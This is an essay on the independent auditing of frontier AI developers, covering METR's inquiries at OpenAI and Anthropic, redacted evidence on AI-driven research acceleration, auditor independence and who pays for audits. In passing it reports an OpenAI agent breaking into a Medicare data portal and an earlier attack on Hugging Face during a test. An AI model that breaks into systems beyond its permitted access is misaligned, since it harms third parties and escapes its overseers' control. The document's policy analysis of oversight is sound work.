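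SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have required yearly audits by third parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, believes it would also have covered the attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and a yearly audit might not have caught events that unfolded over a few weeks. But an auditor could have asked beforehand what OpenAI's staff were supposed to do when a test set off an alarm.

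### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

METR's next large inquiry examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR's staff work there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The inquiry took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly 138 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry.

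METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

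Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because describing how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Other experts, who cannot see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

The published evidence supports a wide range of estimates for the acceleration. METR's main calculation used a combined score from many tests and gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. A reader who wants a narrower range has to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

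| | Hugging Face inquiry | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Three people for six days | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | About fifteen |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information, except scope and terms | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
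| METR's statement on redactions | Nothing else important to its conclusions removed | A majority of the most informative evidence removed |

METR spent far longer at Anthropic and saw a broad range of internal data, but much of what it learned was commercially sensitive, so the greater access did not make its report easier for outsiders to check.

The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold it used as an early warning of risks from automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private data, METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator. The public statement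 could be true and still give readers too much confidence that Anthropic was below the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have reached this conclusion with any confidence.

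### A breach that the government learned of months later

METR began both of its inquiries at a company's invitation. Outsiders cannot ask to investigate an incident they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

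The government therefore learned of the breach at least two months after it happened. The two dates do not show whether OpenAI discovered it late or waited to tell the government. A legal reporting deadline addresses only the second problem, because it usually starts when the company discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the victim within a day of detecting suspicious activity on 19 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference and better monitoring would have helped more.

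### What auditors say about their work

Interviews with auditors suggest that similar obstacles arise in much more ordinary work. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. Auditors described practical and cultural difficulties in getting data from employers and vendors. The city's law does not entitle them to any specific data, so they depend on the cooperation of the companies whose tools they are checking.

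Interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors took on. An employer may expect help complying with the law and an applicant may expect a search for discrimination, yet both can call the result an independent audit. Groves and colleagues blame the law for leaving terms such as "independent auditor" so vague that the industry could decide what they meant.

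For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and reviewed almost 400 audit tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or test a system's performance. Auditors had less support for other tasks, such as discovering what harm people had suffered and getting a company to act on the findings. Someone auditing a hiring tool may therefore have plenty of software for calculating impact ratios but no good way to find applicants whom the tool has treated unfairly.

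Interviews like these reveal obstacles that published audits leave out, but they cannot show how common those obstacles are. Auditors also have a reason to blame companies and vague laws rather than their own methods. However, METR's experience supports what they say about access to data. Its investigators had advanced models and large amounts of computing power, but the records they had received were the main limit on their first two drafts.

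A regulator that wanted to repeat the Hugging Face inquiry would need investigators who can interpret millions of lines of agents' activity. It would also need about $400,000 for computing, at OpenAI's prices, to cover six days of work on a single incident.

### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 report on auditing advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit can establish. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which resembles the best outside testing that companies already allow. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. The highest level requires continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and it is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between countries. They recommend the first level as a starting point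 for all developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A stated level would help readers compare audits that now carry the same label. METR's Hugging Face inquiry was short and relied partly on OpenAI's statements about its own data, so it could not have supported the strongest kind of claim. The investigators said so at length, but a news report that mentions only an "independent investigation" leaves that out.

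Readers would need to know an audit's scope as well as its level, because the level would not show whether the auditors had asked the right questions. Investigators could examine seven agreed questions rigorously and still leave out whether managers ignored a warning.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees a narrower role for outsiders. Its 2025 technical report on third-party assessments treats them as a supplement to a developer's internal work, useful for example when an outside organisation has expertise the developer lacks. A developer can get good advice this way, but if it decides when it needs outside help, it may not ask for a check in areas where it is wrongly confident. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff thought their test could safely continue.

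### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR such access. The company wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

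Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Evaluators who stay inside a company could avoid some of the problems of a short visit. Before an incident, they could learn which records exist. They could also watch how staff respond to an alarm. At OpenAI, the investigators needed three visits to find out how much evidence they were missing.

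Long-term access may make evaluators less willing to criticise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor, because having lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally be a conflict of interest.

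METR's published findings are the best evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic does. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the survey's size and questions. In November, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published a review in which it questioned whether the company had already crossed its warning threshold.

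These findings show that METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, but it lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their conclusions. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot order Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a model's release.

Independence and access conflict mainly because companies control access. Researchers who test a public chatbot need no permission and can publish whatever they find, but they could not have seen Anthropic's private risk report or the falsified records at OpenAI. METR saw both, on terms that required the companies' agreement. A public inspector could have both independence and access if a statute granted the access. The European Commission already has such powers over general-purpose models, so its main constraints are its willingness to use them and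 the skills of its staff.

### Who pays the auditor

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Refusing payment removes the most direct financial pressure, but METR still needs the free use, which a company could withdraw. Donations also may not cover regular audits of every large developer.

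When audits are compulsory, the audited company usually pays the auditor. The EU's platform audits work this way, and X replaced a critical auditor after one round. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay for yearly pollution audits and chose their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met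 the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

Governments could try the same with AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditor. New York plans to charge large developers for the office that will oversee them, so it has a way to collect the money. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can audit the most advanced models and some of them already work with the developers.

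It would also be harder to catch a careless auditor when the audit requires a judgement such as whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, because two honest auditors with the same evidence could disagree. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor can recheck a bias audit of a hiring tool in much the same way if the vendor preserves the tool and the data.
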